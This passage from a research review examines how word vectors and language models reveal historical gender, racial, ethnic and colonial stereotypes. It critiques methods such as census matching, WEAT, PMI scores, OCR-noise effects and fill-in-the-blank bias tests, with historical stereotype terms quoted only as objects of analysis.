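Google News vectors match the census several times more closely than vectors from web pages or Wikipedia. The sets differ in both text and training program, so it is unclear which causes the gap. This matters when comparing a historical model with its corpus, because noise alone may make one set of vectors appear less prejudiced.

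### What a match with the census proves

A match with the census shows that the vectors track an outside fact, and vectors that failed this test would be useless for measuring anything subtler. But the match doesn't show what anyone believed. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical book about famous scientists, published in 1850, all of them men. The writer may have thought women incapable of science, or may have accurately listed the famous scientists of a society that kept women out of the profession. Either way, vectors trained on the book would link science with men.

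If word vectors carry prejudice as well as facts, the prejudice should still be detectable after controlling for census figures on who held each job. To test this, Garg and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who rated how stereotypically male or female 44 occupations were. These ratings predicted the Google News scores better than the census did (an r² of 0.655 against 0.452 for the same occupations). In a regression that included both, the census share was no longer a significant predictor (p = 0.203). After the researchers removed what the census could account for from both the scores and the ratings, the remainders had a correlation of 0.81.

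This is the best evidence in the study that vectors reflect beliefs, but it comes from modern news and modern raters. The surveys that Kozlowski and colleagues used to test their gender, class and race axes are also modern. The remainder isn't all prejudice, either. "Secretary" tops the list of occupations that lay further towards men than predicted from the census, probably because newspapers write so much about secretaries of state and defence.

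For earlier decades, researchers have to rely on the questions psychologists asked at the time. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists published ratings of how strongly people associated 300 adjectives with men or women, and 230 of these adjectives were common enough in the American text to use. The vectors from the matching decades account for less than a tenth of the variation in these ratings. The article gives an r² of at least 0.095, but one regression table in its appendix gives 0.062. With 230 words, the relationship is statistically significant, but it is of little help in working out how people saw a particular trait.

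The oldest surveys are from Princeton University, where psychologists asked students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 which traits were typical of ten ethnic and national groups. Garg and colleagues compared the answers about Chinese people with word vectors. The traits that students chose more often were somewhat closer to Chinese surnames in the vectors. The vectors matched changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 better than they matched the levels, but that result rests on 12 adjectives, and one or two of them could account for much of it. The students were also a narrow sample of Americans. More importantly for historical language models, none of these surveys is older than 1933, so a model with a cutoff of 1875, 1913 or 1930 can't be compared with a survey from its own period.

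### Dating a change in attitudes

Garg and colleagues also looked for turning points. They scored a long list of adjectives in each decade by how much more strongly each was associated with women than with men, then correlated the scores between every pair of decades. The sharpest change was between the 1960s and the 1970s (p < 0.0001), which they connect with the women's movement.

Their appendix repeats the test with vectors from a different algorithm and finds the sharpest break for adjectives between the 1970s and the 1980s. With the original vectors, the sharpest break for occupations is between the 1980s and the 1990s. These results all fit a change in the last third of the century, but any link to the politics of a particular decade depends on the choice of algorithm and word list.

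The rankings of single adjectives are even less reliable. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most tied to women in the 1920s and had left the top hundred by the 1990s, which fits the decline of hysteria as a diagnosis. But "masculine" ranked third in the 1980s, presumably because books about gender used "masculine" and "women" in the same passages. An adjective can therefore rank high for a group even if writers didn't attribute the trait to that group.

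The study compared its list of Asian surnames, most of them Chinese, with its list for White Americans. In the 1910s, the adjectives most closely associated with the Asian names included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By the 1990s they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", closer to the later stereotype of a quiet, hard-working minority. Garg and colleagues found abrupt shifts in these associations between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. They link the earlier shift to immigration after a 1965 change in the law, and the later one to continuing immigration and the emergence of a second generation.

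The evidence for this story has weaknesses. The top adjectives for the 1920s begin with "mellow" and "relaxed", which doesn't suggest a decade of hostility, though "hateful" and "venomous" come a little further down. The surname list includes "khan" and "shah", which are also titles of rulers, so some of the 1910s adjectives about cruelty may come from books about Mongol conquerors and Persian kings. Hispanic surnames were meant as a control because no single event dominated Hispanic immigration, yet the appendix reports a break for them between the 1920s and 1930s (p = 0.0016). If a break can appear without an obvious event, an event near a break is weaker evidence of a link between the two than it seems.

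The trend for a whole group of words is more convincing. The association between Asian surnames and adjectives often applied to outsiders, such as "devious" and "brutal", weakened fairly steadily over the century, except around the Second World War.

### Which associations with women weakened?

Jones and colleagues used Google Books word vectors for 20 decades, starting in 1800. They took eight words for each sex and eight for each of four fields: career, family, science and the arts. For each field, they subtracted its average cosine similarity with the female words from its average with the male words. Overall, career and science were closer to the male words, and family and the arts were closer to the female words.

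The average size of the four gaps fell from 0.054 at the start of the period to 0.019 at the end, a drop of nearly two thirds. The decline was statistically significant for career, family and the arts. For science it was about half as steep as for career, and it wasn't significant after a strict correction for testing four fields. The science list also includes "Einstein" and "NASA", which can't have contributed anything meaningful to the scores for the early nineteenth century.

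A shrinking gap can come about in two ways, so Jones and colleagues looked at each side separately for career and family:

| Association | Change in cosine per decade | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and career | +0.0016 | yes |
| Men and family | +0.0021 | yes |
| Women and family | +0.0006 | no |
| Men and career | −0.0001 | no |

The associations of women with family and men with career stayed about the same. The gaps narrowed because words for women moved closer to career words and words for men moved closer to family words. The data didn't support Jones and colleagues' expectation that the link between women and career would grow faster than the link between men and family, which they based on an analogy with women who took paid jobs and kept most of the housework.

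The same breakdown would be useful for testing a historical model, because the gap alone can't distinguish between two possible errors. If the model's gap for career is smaller than its corpus's, the model might have linked women with careers more than its sources did, perhaps because modern text had leaked in. Or it might have linked men with careers too weakly, which would suggest poor training.

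### Fourteen groups over 200 years

Because Jones and colleagues chose four fields in advance, they couldn't have found a stereotype outside them. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, let the traits emerge from a long list instead. They covered 14 groups defined by race or nationality, sex, age, weight and wealth, each paired with a comparison group. The procedure for each decade from 1800 to 1999 was roughly this:

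1. Take a list of about 600 traits, of which 400 had usable vectors, and average each trait's cosine with all the labels for a group.
2. Subtract the same average for the comparison group, such as the rich for the poor.
3. Rank the traits by this difference and keep the top ten.
4. Average the ten traits' ratings for pleasantness, on a scale from −4 to +4. The ratings come from modern people.

The top traits changed quickly, and on average only 34% of a group's top ten reappeared in the next decade's list. For Black people compared with White people, the list for 1800 included "rebellious" and "deceitful", the one for 1900 "untidy" and "wasteful", and the one for 1990 "grouchy" and "greedy". Some of this turnover is probably noise, since small errors in the vectors can reorder the top of a ranking. Scores across the full trait list were steadier. Averaged over the groups, scores for 1800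 had a correlation of 0.82 with those for 1810 and 0.52 with those for 1990. Racial and national groups changed more than groups based on sex, age, weight or wealth.

The top ten traits associated with each group changed much less in tone than in content. Nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in the pleasantness of their traits over two centuries. The traits for fat people, Native Americans, Asians and the young became less positive. Only the traits for the poor improved, from strongly to weakly negative, though "helpless" was the top trait for the poor in all 20 decades.

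This conflicts with the Princeton surveys. In 1933, 75% of the students called Black Americans lazy and 84% called them superstitious. When the survey was repeated in the 2000s, the figures were 11% and 3%. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students had become unwilling to admit to negative stereotypes, while books reveal them indirectly. That is plausible, but old attitudes could also persist in the vectors after most people had dropped them, as Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge. A book takes time to reach print, libraries hold reprints, and a history written in 1980 may describe how people in 1800 saw women.

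Another, simpler possibility is that the differences behind a top-ten list shrank without changing the list, just as they can shrink without changing WEAT's effect size. If the difference between the poor and the rich fell by four fifths for every trait, the ranking and its average tone wouldn't change.

Something like this seems to have happened with men and women. The correlation between their full trait profiles rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in 1990, so by then writers were associating nearly the same traits with both. The correlation between Black and White profiles fell from 0.60 in 1800 to 0.42 in 1900, then rose to 0.73 in 1990. Charlesworth and colleagues found the general convergence less consistent when they repeated the analysis on a smaller American corpus. The convergence between men and women also explains how Jones and colleagues could find gender stereotypes fading in the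 same collection of vectors, since they measured the size of the gap, while the top-ten lists show the traits most distinctive of a group.

The later study *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* started from an established list of 93 stigmatised identities and conditions, merged those that a single word couldn't distinguish, and also concluded that negativity persisted. Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* describes a later project in which Charlesworth and others added the New York Times archive and web pages to the books, covering 115 years. They examined the traits closest to each group and the underlying meaning of those traits. Charlesworth says society can appear to make progress while "hidden messages" persist.

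Nearly all of this research treats each group separately, a limitation that *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* tries to address. A vector for "women" averages over all the women the books mention, who were mostly not poor and not Black. Adding the vector for "Black" to the vector for "women" doesn't show what writers thought of Black women, because some stereotypes apply only to the combination.

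### Jews in nineteenth-century French print

The English-language studies provide little evidence about newspapers before 1900, which are a large part of the training text for some historical models. In *Representation of Jews and Anti-Jewish Bias in 19th Century French Public Discourse* (2022), Levis Sullam, Minello and colleagues used 54,403 books and 245,188 issues of periodicals from the French national library, published between 1789 and 1914. They divided the text into periods of about 500 million words each, trained vectors on each period, and measured how close "juif" and "juifs" (Jew and Jews) were to words from religious, economic, conspiratorial and racial traditions of hostility.

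Religious terms such as "impie" (impious) and "infidèle" (infidel) moved away from Jews over the century, while racial terms moved steadily closer. The economic stereotype also changed. Words for moneylending became less closely associated with Jews, though they stayed among the nearest neighbours. "Banquier" (banker) and "capitaliste" moved closer in two waves, one under the Second Empire of the 1850s and 1860s and one towards the end of the century. "Traître" (traitor) was already moving closer during the Second Empire, decades before the Dreyfus affair, in which the French army falsely convicted a Jewish officer of treason.

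France's Jewish population stayed at about 40,000 throughout, so population growth can't explain these shifts. That makes them better evidence of changing attitudes than a trend that matches changes in population. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jewish financiers such as the Rothschilds and the Pereires did become more prominent, and even a neutral newspaper would have mentioned them more often.

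Levis Sullam and colleagues also built axes from pairs of opposites, such as pious and impious, and compared Jews with Catholics, Protestants and Muslims. Jews were portrayed most negatively on every axis and were the only group with consistently negative racial associations. The overall bias grew until the 1890s and then levelled off, so much of the growth came before the antisemitic movements of that decade. Economic hostility attached more to the plural "juifs", while suspicion of conspiracy, with its image of a lone plotter, attached more to the singular "juif".

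The choice of documents limits the comparison between religions. The corpus contains only texts with at least one keyword related to Jews, and the keyword list drew on expressions that historians associate with religious and economic antisemitism. The corpus therefore shows only how writers described Protestants and Muslims in such texts. For the same reason, the published scores would be a poor benchmark for a language model trained on the library's whole collection.

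A few popular authors can also noticeably affect the associations. Levis Sullam and colleagues removed the 30 writers with the most books in the 1851–1871 corpus, mostly novelists, including Alexandre Dumas with 114 books and Victor Hugo with 58. The religious and economic associations hardly changed, but the average cosine between "juif" and words for conspiracy fell from 0.26 to 0.21, so about a fifth of that association had come from these writers' books. Even without Dumas's books, "errant" (wandering) and "Laquedem", both from the title of his novel about the Wandering Jew, remained among the 50 words closest to "juif", because other writers referred to the novel.

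## What do word vectors show about slavery and colonial rule?

Only a few studies have applied word vectors to colonial text, and most use newspapers. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) studies newspapers from the colonial Caribbean, which described women very differently depending on their race. It therefore measures race and gender together, unlike the studies of English-language books.

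Their corpus has 13,148 files and about 5.9 million sentences. Most of it comes from a large online collection of Caribbean newspapers, and the rest comes from English-Danish papers from St Croix, then a Danish colony. They divided it into three periods: 1751–1790, a time of wars and slave rebellions; 1791–1825, a time of revolutions; and 1826–1876, when slavery ended in much of the region. More than half of the issues are from the last period.

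These dates limit what the study can show about abolition. Britain freed the enslaved people in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, and Denmark did so in 1848. Both events fall inside the third period, so its vectors mix notices of slave sales with news from decades after slavery. A difference between the second and third periods might come from abolition, but it might also have begun earlier.

### Finding people in the newspapers

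Borenstein and colleagues used a program that groups all the references to one person in an article, so that "Josephine", "the girl" and "she" form one entry. They then sorted the entries by keywords, such as "wife" or "she" for women and "negro", "mulatto" or "african" for non-white people. Newspapers rarely described anyone as white, so they counted everyone without a non-white keyword as white. One of the researchers checked a sample of 56 entries by hand.

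| Group | Entries | Correct in the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 387,292 | 89% |
| Women | 78,821 | 79% |
| Non-white people | 8,525 | 89% |
| White people (everyone else) | 592,943 | 75% |

Many of the false "women" were ships, which newspapers called "she". More seriously, the method classes only 1.4% of the entries as non-white, although most people in these colonies were of African descent. This is partly because the newspapers wrote little about them, but the method also undercounts them. For example, it classes an enslaved man who appears only as "Dick" as white. Only 1,548 entries are for non-white women, so a few unusual notices could affect the results for them.

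### Adjectives for race and gender

To find the adjectives typical of each group, the study uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(group, word) = log [ p(group, word) / (p(group) × p(word)) ]

An adjective's gender score is its PMI with women minus its PMI with men. The overall frequency of the word cancels out, which leaves

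log [ p(word | women) / p(word | men) ]

If "beautiful" made up 20 of every 1,000 adjectives for women and 5 of every 1,000 for men, its score would be log 4, or about 1.39. A second score does the same for race, so each adjective has a position on a map with gender on one axis and race on the other.

On this map, "brave" and "ingenious" are associated with white men, "pretty" and "beautiful" with white women, "active" and "tall" with non-white men, and "elderly" with non-white women. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that the usual gender stereotypes appear only for white people. The adjectives fit this conclusion, but examples in the paper's appendix suggest that part of the difference comes from the kind of text. The "ingenious" man is a clockmaker from Exeter, England, while "active" describes a young Black woman for sale and "elderly" comes from a notice about a runaway. The white group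 includes people in foreign news, whereas many descriptions of non-white people come from advertisements placed to sell or recapture them.

Another example is a notice about a young African man, Dick, with a "blind mark". The word "blind" is far to one side of the race axis, but here it describes the mark, probably a faint brand on his skin, not his eyesight.

The researchers also scored the adjectives with a modern dictionary of emotional ratings. Non-white women had the most pleasant adjectives of the four groups and non-white men the least pleasant. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that sellers described women as agreeable because it made them easier to sell or hire out. If so, the women's high pleasantness score reflects how the market worked rather than respect for them. Words for women and non-white people also scored lower for power than those for white men. These scores rose over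 the three periods, but a clear gap remained.

### Tests with the names of countries

For WEAT, researchers usually represent race with lists of personal names. Borenstein and colleagues knew of no list of common non-white names from the period, and the newspapers seldom named non-white people, so they compared Caribbean countries with European ones instead and ran a separate test for African countries. A historian helped them add two contrasts suited to the period: manual versus non-manual labour, and crime versus lawfulness.

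Caribbean countries were strongly associated with manual labour, mainly in the earlier periods. The paper connects this with white migrants who arrived from 1750 onwards. Slavery seems at least as likely an explanation, because sale notices listed the trades of enslaved people and would have put words like "cook" and "carpenter" near the names of islands. Those notices stopped when slavery did, which would have weakened the association in later periods.

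Words for women were also closer than words for men to words for manual labour, the reverse of the result from vectors trained on modern news. The researchers attribute this to the period's failure to recognise women's intellectual and administrative work. The choice of words may also have contributed, since the list of manual jobs includes "maid", "servant" and "washer". "Maid" is on the list of female words too, but one shared word can't have moved the average far.

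The link between women and family, as opposed to career, grew stronger over the three periods. Jones and colleagues found that it weakened in English-language books, but they studied a different kind of text over two centuries. The Caribbean results are also hard to reuse as a benchmark, because the paper charts its WEAT scores without printing the values. Its appendix lists words such as "wise" and "clever" under appearance and words such as "bald" and "pretty" under intelligence. If only the table is mislabelled, the scores are unaffected, but if the program used the same labels, the result for appearance and intelligence is reversed.

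### Do scanning errors change the scores?

The digitized newspapers had many OCR errors. "Government" became "goverament", "sugar" became "sngar", and "sold", printed with the old long s, became "fold". Borenstein and colleagues first ran a program that corrects simple errors by rule, including many confusions of s and f. They then compared eight ways of training word vectors on the resulting text.

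They judged each method on its stability, measured by the 20-neighbour overlap between runs. They also tested the vectors on 110 common misspellings, measuring how often the correct word was among a misspelling's five nearest neighbours. The table shows the four methods with 100 numbers per vector. The four with 300 were generally a little less stable.

| Text split into | Minimum occurrences | Stability | Correct word among the nearest five | Misspellings with a vector |
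|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 20 | 0.59 | 64% | 74% |
| Whole words | 100 | 0.65 | 48% | 56% |
| Word fragments | 20 | 0.66 | 37% | 94% |
| Word fragments | 100 | 0.66 | 37% | 94% |

To compromise between the two criteria, the researchers chose whole words that occurred at least 20 times. They report that their bias results didn't vary much between runs.

Stable results can still be wrong, because every run contains the same errors. Borenstein and colleagues never calculated bias scores on a corrected version of the text, so their study can't show whether OCR errors raised or lowered the scores. The closest evidence comes from Todorov and Colavizza's *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022), although it measured changes in words' neighbours rather than prejudice. They trained each type of model twice, once on human-checked text and once on the OCR version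 of the same documents, in four languages. The worse the OCR, the fewer neighbours the two versions had in common. On these small corpora, simple static vectors kept more of their neighbours than BERT and ALBERT, two models that produce contextual vectors. The same errors may therefore affect a historical language model and its corpus differently, which matters when comparing them.

The effect of OCR errors on a bias score probably depends on where they fall. If a fifth of the occurrences of "sold" turn into "fold" at random, "sold" still has plenty of good examples and its vector should barely move. A rare word, though, could drop below the minimum count and vanish from the test. Random errors in the surrounding words add unrelated context, which tends to blur the difference between two groups and make a prejudice look weaker. Errors that fall more heavily on one group are a bigger problem.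 If the small print of runaway notices scans worse than the news columns, the vectors will lose more of the evidence about enslaved people than about their owners. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) found a related imbalance, with Black newspapers under-represented in the tests that developers use to judge OCR programs.

An overall error rate can't reveal this kind of imbalance. Kocur checked for signs such as digits inside words and estimates that OCR corrupted 1.57% of the scanned words in the Polish corpus. Checks like these would miss an error that produces another real word, such as "fold".

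One remedy is to merge the misspellings of important words before measuring anything. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (Park and Cordell, 2025), a study of "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century American newspapers, used vectors built from groups of letters to find likely variants such as "slove", and people then decided which were errors. Another remedy is to have an AI model read the page images directly, but the model can introduce its own errors. The OCR survey describes a test of GPT-4o on Russian manuscripts in which 59% of the errors were characters from the wrong period. Newer models may do better, but a builder would still need to check whether they make the text look newer or older than it is.

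### Slavery and labour in a Curaçao newspaper

Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-View Analysis of Multiple Languages in Colonial Newspapers*, come closer to dating a change around 1863, when the Netherlands abolished slavery in its colonies. They trained separate vectors for each year of a mostly Dutch newspaper from Curaçao, covering 1816 to 1882. For each word, they took its average cosine with "sale", "price", "buy" and "owner", then subtracted its average cosine with "riot", "dangerous", "vagrant" and "steal". The score is positive if the word is closer to trade in property and negative if it is closer to threat.

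| Word | 1817 | 1840 | 1847 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slaaf (slave) | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| vrijman (free man) | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| arbeider (worker) | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| inboorling (native) | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| vreemdeling (stranger) | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The score for "slaaf" had fallen by two thirds by 1847, sixteen years before abolition. Almost all of the fall to 1870 came from a drop in the average cosine with property, from 0.42 to 0.08, while the cosine with threat rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. Su and colleagues conclude that colonial society continued to treat people as commodities, but that workers took the place of slaves.

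The scores for free men make that conclusion doubtful. In 1817, "vrijman" was closer to the property words than "slaaf" was, presumably because free men bought and owned things. The measure doesn't distinguish buyers from people for sale. A rising score for "arbeider" might therefore mean that newspapers treated workers as goods, or only that they wrote more about wages and prices.

Su and colleagues also measured whether "arbeid" (labour) lay closer to "slave", "toil", "forced" and "master" or to "wage", "contract", "strike" and "pay". Soon after 1863, "arbeid" moved from being closer to the first group to being closer to the second. Of the results from colonial newspapers, this one matches abolition most closely. However, we would expect this shift after a change in the law, even if writers' views of Black workers stayed the same.

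The data are also thin. The corpus has about 49 issues per year, and a word only had to occur at least three times in a year to get a vector. Material about slavery became scarce after 1863, so the vector for "slaaf" in 1870 may be based on very few sentences. The changes for "slaaf" were statistically significant, but with four words on each side, the choice of words could affect the result more than sampling error.

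### Other studies of imperial language

Larger Dutch newspapers have enough text for steadier vectors. Zhu, Paccosi and van Erp (2025), in *Tracing Colonial Discourse in Dutch Historical Newspapers*, followed colonial terms through two national papers from 1860 to 1960, using 55 to 511 million words per paper in each period. They measured how far each word's vector had moved since the nineteenth century. Two sources can get nearly the same score for different reasons. The scores for "moor" were similar in both papers, but in the earliest period its neighbours in *De Telegraaf* were words such as "arabier" and "turk", while in *Algemeen Handelsblad* they included Cassio and Rodolpho, characters from plays and operas.

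Scanning errors remained even with this much text. In *De Telegraaf* of 1900–1939, the nearest neighbours of "moor" were strings such as "aooll" and "rfnt". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how OCR affected their results. They also suggest that the liberal *Handelsblad* became more derogatory about "koelies" (contract labourers). Part of their evidence is that "walglijk" (disgusting) was among the word's neighbours after 1940. This is weak evidence, because the same short list includes camel drivers and another scanning error.

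Comparable work on the British Empire is scarce. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2019), in *Semantic Change in the Language of UK Parliamentary Debates*, used word vectors to compare two eras of debate, but studied changes of meaning in general. *Empire, migration and race in the British parliament (1803–2005)* examines imperial language in Hansard, the record of those debates, using the methods of corpus linguistics. Van Eijnatten and Ros (2019), in *The Eurocentric Fallacy*, used vectors to study "civilization", but in Dutch newspapers. There seems to be no vector study of prejudice in missionary letters or the records of the East India Company. There are therefore few earlier results to compare with those from a model trained on British imperial text, such as TimeCapsule.

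### Why empire is harder to measure than gender

No pair of words distinguishes colonisers from colonised people the way "he" and "she" distinguish men from women. Newspapers stated a person's race when the person was Black but not when the person was white, so a researcher can collect thousands of sentences about Black people but has to guess which of the unlabelled people were white.

The labels also change meaning. "Native" once identified people by where they were born, but in British southern Africa it came to refer to a race. *When natives became Africans* traces this change through colonial usage. The Dutch "inboorling" changed similarly. Kozlowski and colleagues chose not to track race through the twentieth century, partly because they would have needed different seed words from one decade to the next.

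Names of countries avoid some of these problems, but their vectors also reflect geography and trade. "Jamaica" will lie close to "sugar" and "cargo" whatever a writer thinks of Jamaicans, and the name covers planters as well as the people they enslaved. Some names also have other meanings. The Caribbean study's African list includes "guinea", which was also a British coin, and its European list includes "georgia", which was also an American state. Running the same test on Liverpool or Bordeaux, ports that also traded in sugar, would be a useful check. If they lie as close to manual labour as Jamaica does, the score is probably measuring trade.

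Finally, colonised people wrote very little of the text. Borenstein and colleagues note that Europeans wrote most of the Caribbean newspapers and that only a few wealthy white men could afford to advertise in them. A runaway notice describes an escape in the words of the owner who wanted the person back. A language model trained on these newspapers could reproduce every bias score measured from them and still have learned almost nothing about what enslaved people thought of their owners.

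## How is bias measured in models that read words in context?

Nearly all the results so far come from static vectors. Most historical language models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer contains several sets of vectors, so researchers comparing one of these models with its corpus must choose which set to measure, or instead measure the probabilities the model gives to words.

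### Where the vectors are in a transformer

A model first looks up each token in an input table, which has one fixed vector per token. A stack of hidden layers then adjusts these vectors to their context, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to calculate its output, a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to fill in blanks, so the words on both sides of a token affect its vector. GPT-2 and most of the new historical models process text from left to right, so in "the nurse was a brute" the word "brute" doesn't affect their vector for "nurse".

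The model's input table is the closest thing it has to a set of static vectors, and bias in it can be measured without choosing sentences to put the words in. But the table has one vector per token, and a word like "governess" may be split into two or three tokens, leaving it without a single vector. A stereotype may also be weak in the table and appear only after the model's layers have combined information from several words.

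In the hidden layers, a word's vector depends heavily on the sentence chosen. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences and found that they became less alike from layer to layer. On average, one fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. Words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, so the variation comes from the range of sentences a word appears in, not just from its having several meanings.

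### Association tests in sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted WEAT by putting each word into sentences with almost no content, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". They took one vector for each whole sentence and otherwise calculated the score as in WEAT. Tan and Celis, in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), used similar sentences but took the vector of the word itself.

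Some of the template results make little sense. The link between men and mathematics should resemble the link between men and science, since both tests contrast a technical field with the arts. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, they were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues conclude that the test can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent.

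A template is also just one context among many. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with real sentences from 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2014:

1. For each word in the test, pick a random sentence that contains it and take the word's vector from the top layer.
2. Calculate the WEAT effect size, d, from these vectors.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take a weighted average of the effect sizes.

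The average is

combined d = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here Vᵢ is the variance within draw i, and σ² is the variance between draws. The table compares three results with those from the templates. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, which may explain part of the difference.

| Association | BERT, templates | GPT, templates | BERT, sampled | GPT, sampled | GPT-2, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
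| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Male names with career, female with family | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American with unpleasant | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

All nine results from sampled sentences have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but with 10,000 draws even a small average effect can have a very low p-value. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across draws, the standard error of their average is 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005, and an average of 0.03 is six standard errors from zero. The researcher chooses the number of draws, so the size of the effect is much more informative than its p-value.

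The choice of sentences also affects the scores. When Guo and Caliskan gave all the models the same set of sentences, BERT's score for careers fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and GPT-2's score for names changed sign, from −0.19 to 0.09. For a historical model, the sentences should come from its own period, but those sentences contain prejudice. Even a modern model might produce a hostile-looking vector for "Irish" if given a hostile Victorian paragraph. Running the same sentences through a modern model would show how much of the score comes from the sentences alone.

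Guo and Caliskan rank GPT-2 as the least biased of the models they tested and suggest that vectors that depend heavily on context carry weaker general stereotypes.

 But GPT-2 also scored only 0.14 on the flower check, so the measure may barely work on its top layer.

### Why cosines mislead in the upper layers

The narrow cone that Ono and colleagues corrected by whitening is tightest in the upper layers. Ethayarajh found that random pairs of words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in the lower and middle layers, rising to almost 1 in the last. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the crowding to a handful of the 768 numbers in each vector. In BERT's second-to-last layer, one number accounted for 88% of the average cosine. After they deleted it, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the model's ranking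 of which word pairs were most similar changed. In static word2vec vectors, deleting the number that contributed most to the average cosine changed almost nothing.

The toy vectors from earlier show how this happens. "Nurse" was (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.95 with "woman" (0, 1) and 0.32 with "man" (1, 0). If all three words are given a third entry of 50, the cosines become 0.999 and 0.998, and the difference between them almost vanishes.

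Worse, the dominant numbers often depend on things unrelated to meaning, such as whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text. Suppose the third entry is 50 for the first word of a sentence and 5 elsewhere. If "nurse" and "man" come first in their sentences and "woman" doesn't, the cosine of "nurse" is 0.998 with "man" and 0.990 with "woman", so "nurse" is now closer to "man" and the stereotype is reversed. Templates can cause this error by putting the same word in different positions, as "Katie" comes first in "Katie is here" and third in "This is Katie". When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant numbers in GPT-2's last layer to zero, the model's predictions hardly changed, so cosines in that layer mostly measure something that has little effect on what the model writes.

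Ethayarajh's correction is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs. A cosine of 0.95 then counts as low in a layer where random pairs average 0.99. This helps in judging a single cosine but does nothing for WEAT, which subtracts one cosine from another and so cancels any constant. Standardising the vectors is more useful:

z = (x − μ) / σ

For each entry, x is its value, μ is its average over many words in context and σ is its standard deviation. Standardising prevents any entry from dominating because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with subtracting only the average, subtracting the average and removing the few directions with the most variation, and replacing each vector's entries with their ranks. They judged each method by how well the cosines matched people's ratings of word similarity, and standardising did best. Subtracting the average wasn't enough for GPT-2's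 last layer, where one to three entries still drove the differences.

### Filling in a blank

Another approach avoids cosines and uses the model's output. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, gave BERT sentences such as "… is a programmer" and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. "He" may be likelier simply because it is a commoner word, so they blanked out the occupation as well and measured each pronoun's base rate. The score for each pronoun is

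association = log (probability with the occupation / probability without it)

and the bias is the score for "he" minus the score for "she". With invented probabilities:

| Sentence | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| … is a physician | 60% | 20% |
| … is a governess | 5% | 40% |
| … is a … | 30% | 10% |

For "physician", "he" is three times as likely as "she", but each pronoun is twice as likely as its base rate, so the bias is log 2 − log 2 = 0. For "governess", the bias is log (5/30) − log (40/10) = −1.79 − 1.39 = −3.18, a strong lean towards women.

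The correction matters for a corpus like TimeCapsule's, which has five masculine pronouns for every feminine one. But it also removes any prejudice that consists of leaving women out, so it makes sense to report the uncorrected probabilities too.

Kurita and colleagues ran five standard bias tests on BERT. They found no significant bias when they used WEAT on final-layer vectors, but significant bias in all five tests with the fill-in method. The effect size for careers was 0.50 with WEAT and 1.13 with the fill-in method. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they also replaced awkward target words. For example, the race test used "black people" and "white people" in place of personal names.

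Another result suggests that the base-rate correction is incomplete. BERT associated 80.0% of a list of positive traits more strongly with men than with women, but also 78.9% of a list of negative traits. A stereotype is unlikely to link most traits, good and bad, to men, so the score probably leans towards "he" in general. Comparing the scores of two traits or two occupations is therefore safer than comparing either score with zero.

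This method is especially useful for testing fidelity because its score has a direct counterpart in the corpus. The score has the same form as the difference in PMI that Borenstein and colleagues calculated from Caribbean newspapers. A researcher can count how often "he" and "she" occur with "physician" in the training text, divide by their overall frequencies, and compare the result with the model's score. Exact matches for a template will be rare, so the count has to include similar sentences, and the researcher should test the model on the same mixture.

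A left-to-right model can't use words after the blank. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) adapts the method by having the model continue an unfinished sentence, and gets the base rate by replacing the original word with a neutral one. For gender, a researcher could compare the model's predictions for the next word after "The physician said that" and after "The person said that". *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) found that the fill-in method worked less well in German, which marks gender on its nouns. Polish marks gender on many nouns and on past-tense verbs, so the Polish models would need different sentences.

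### Comparing paired sentences

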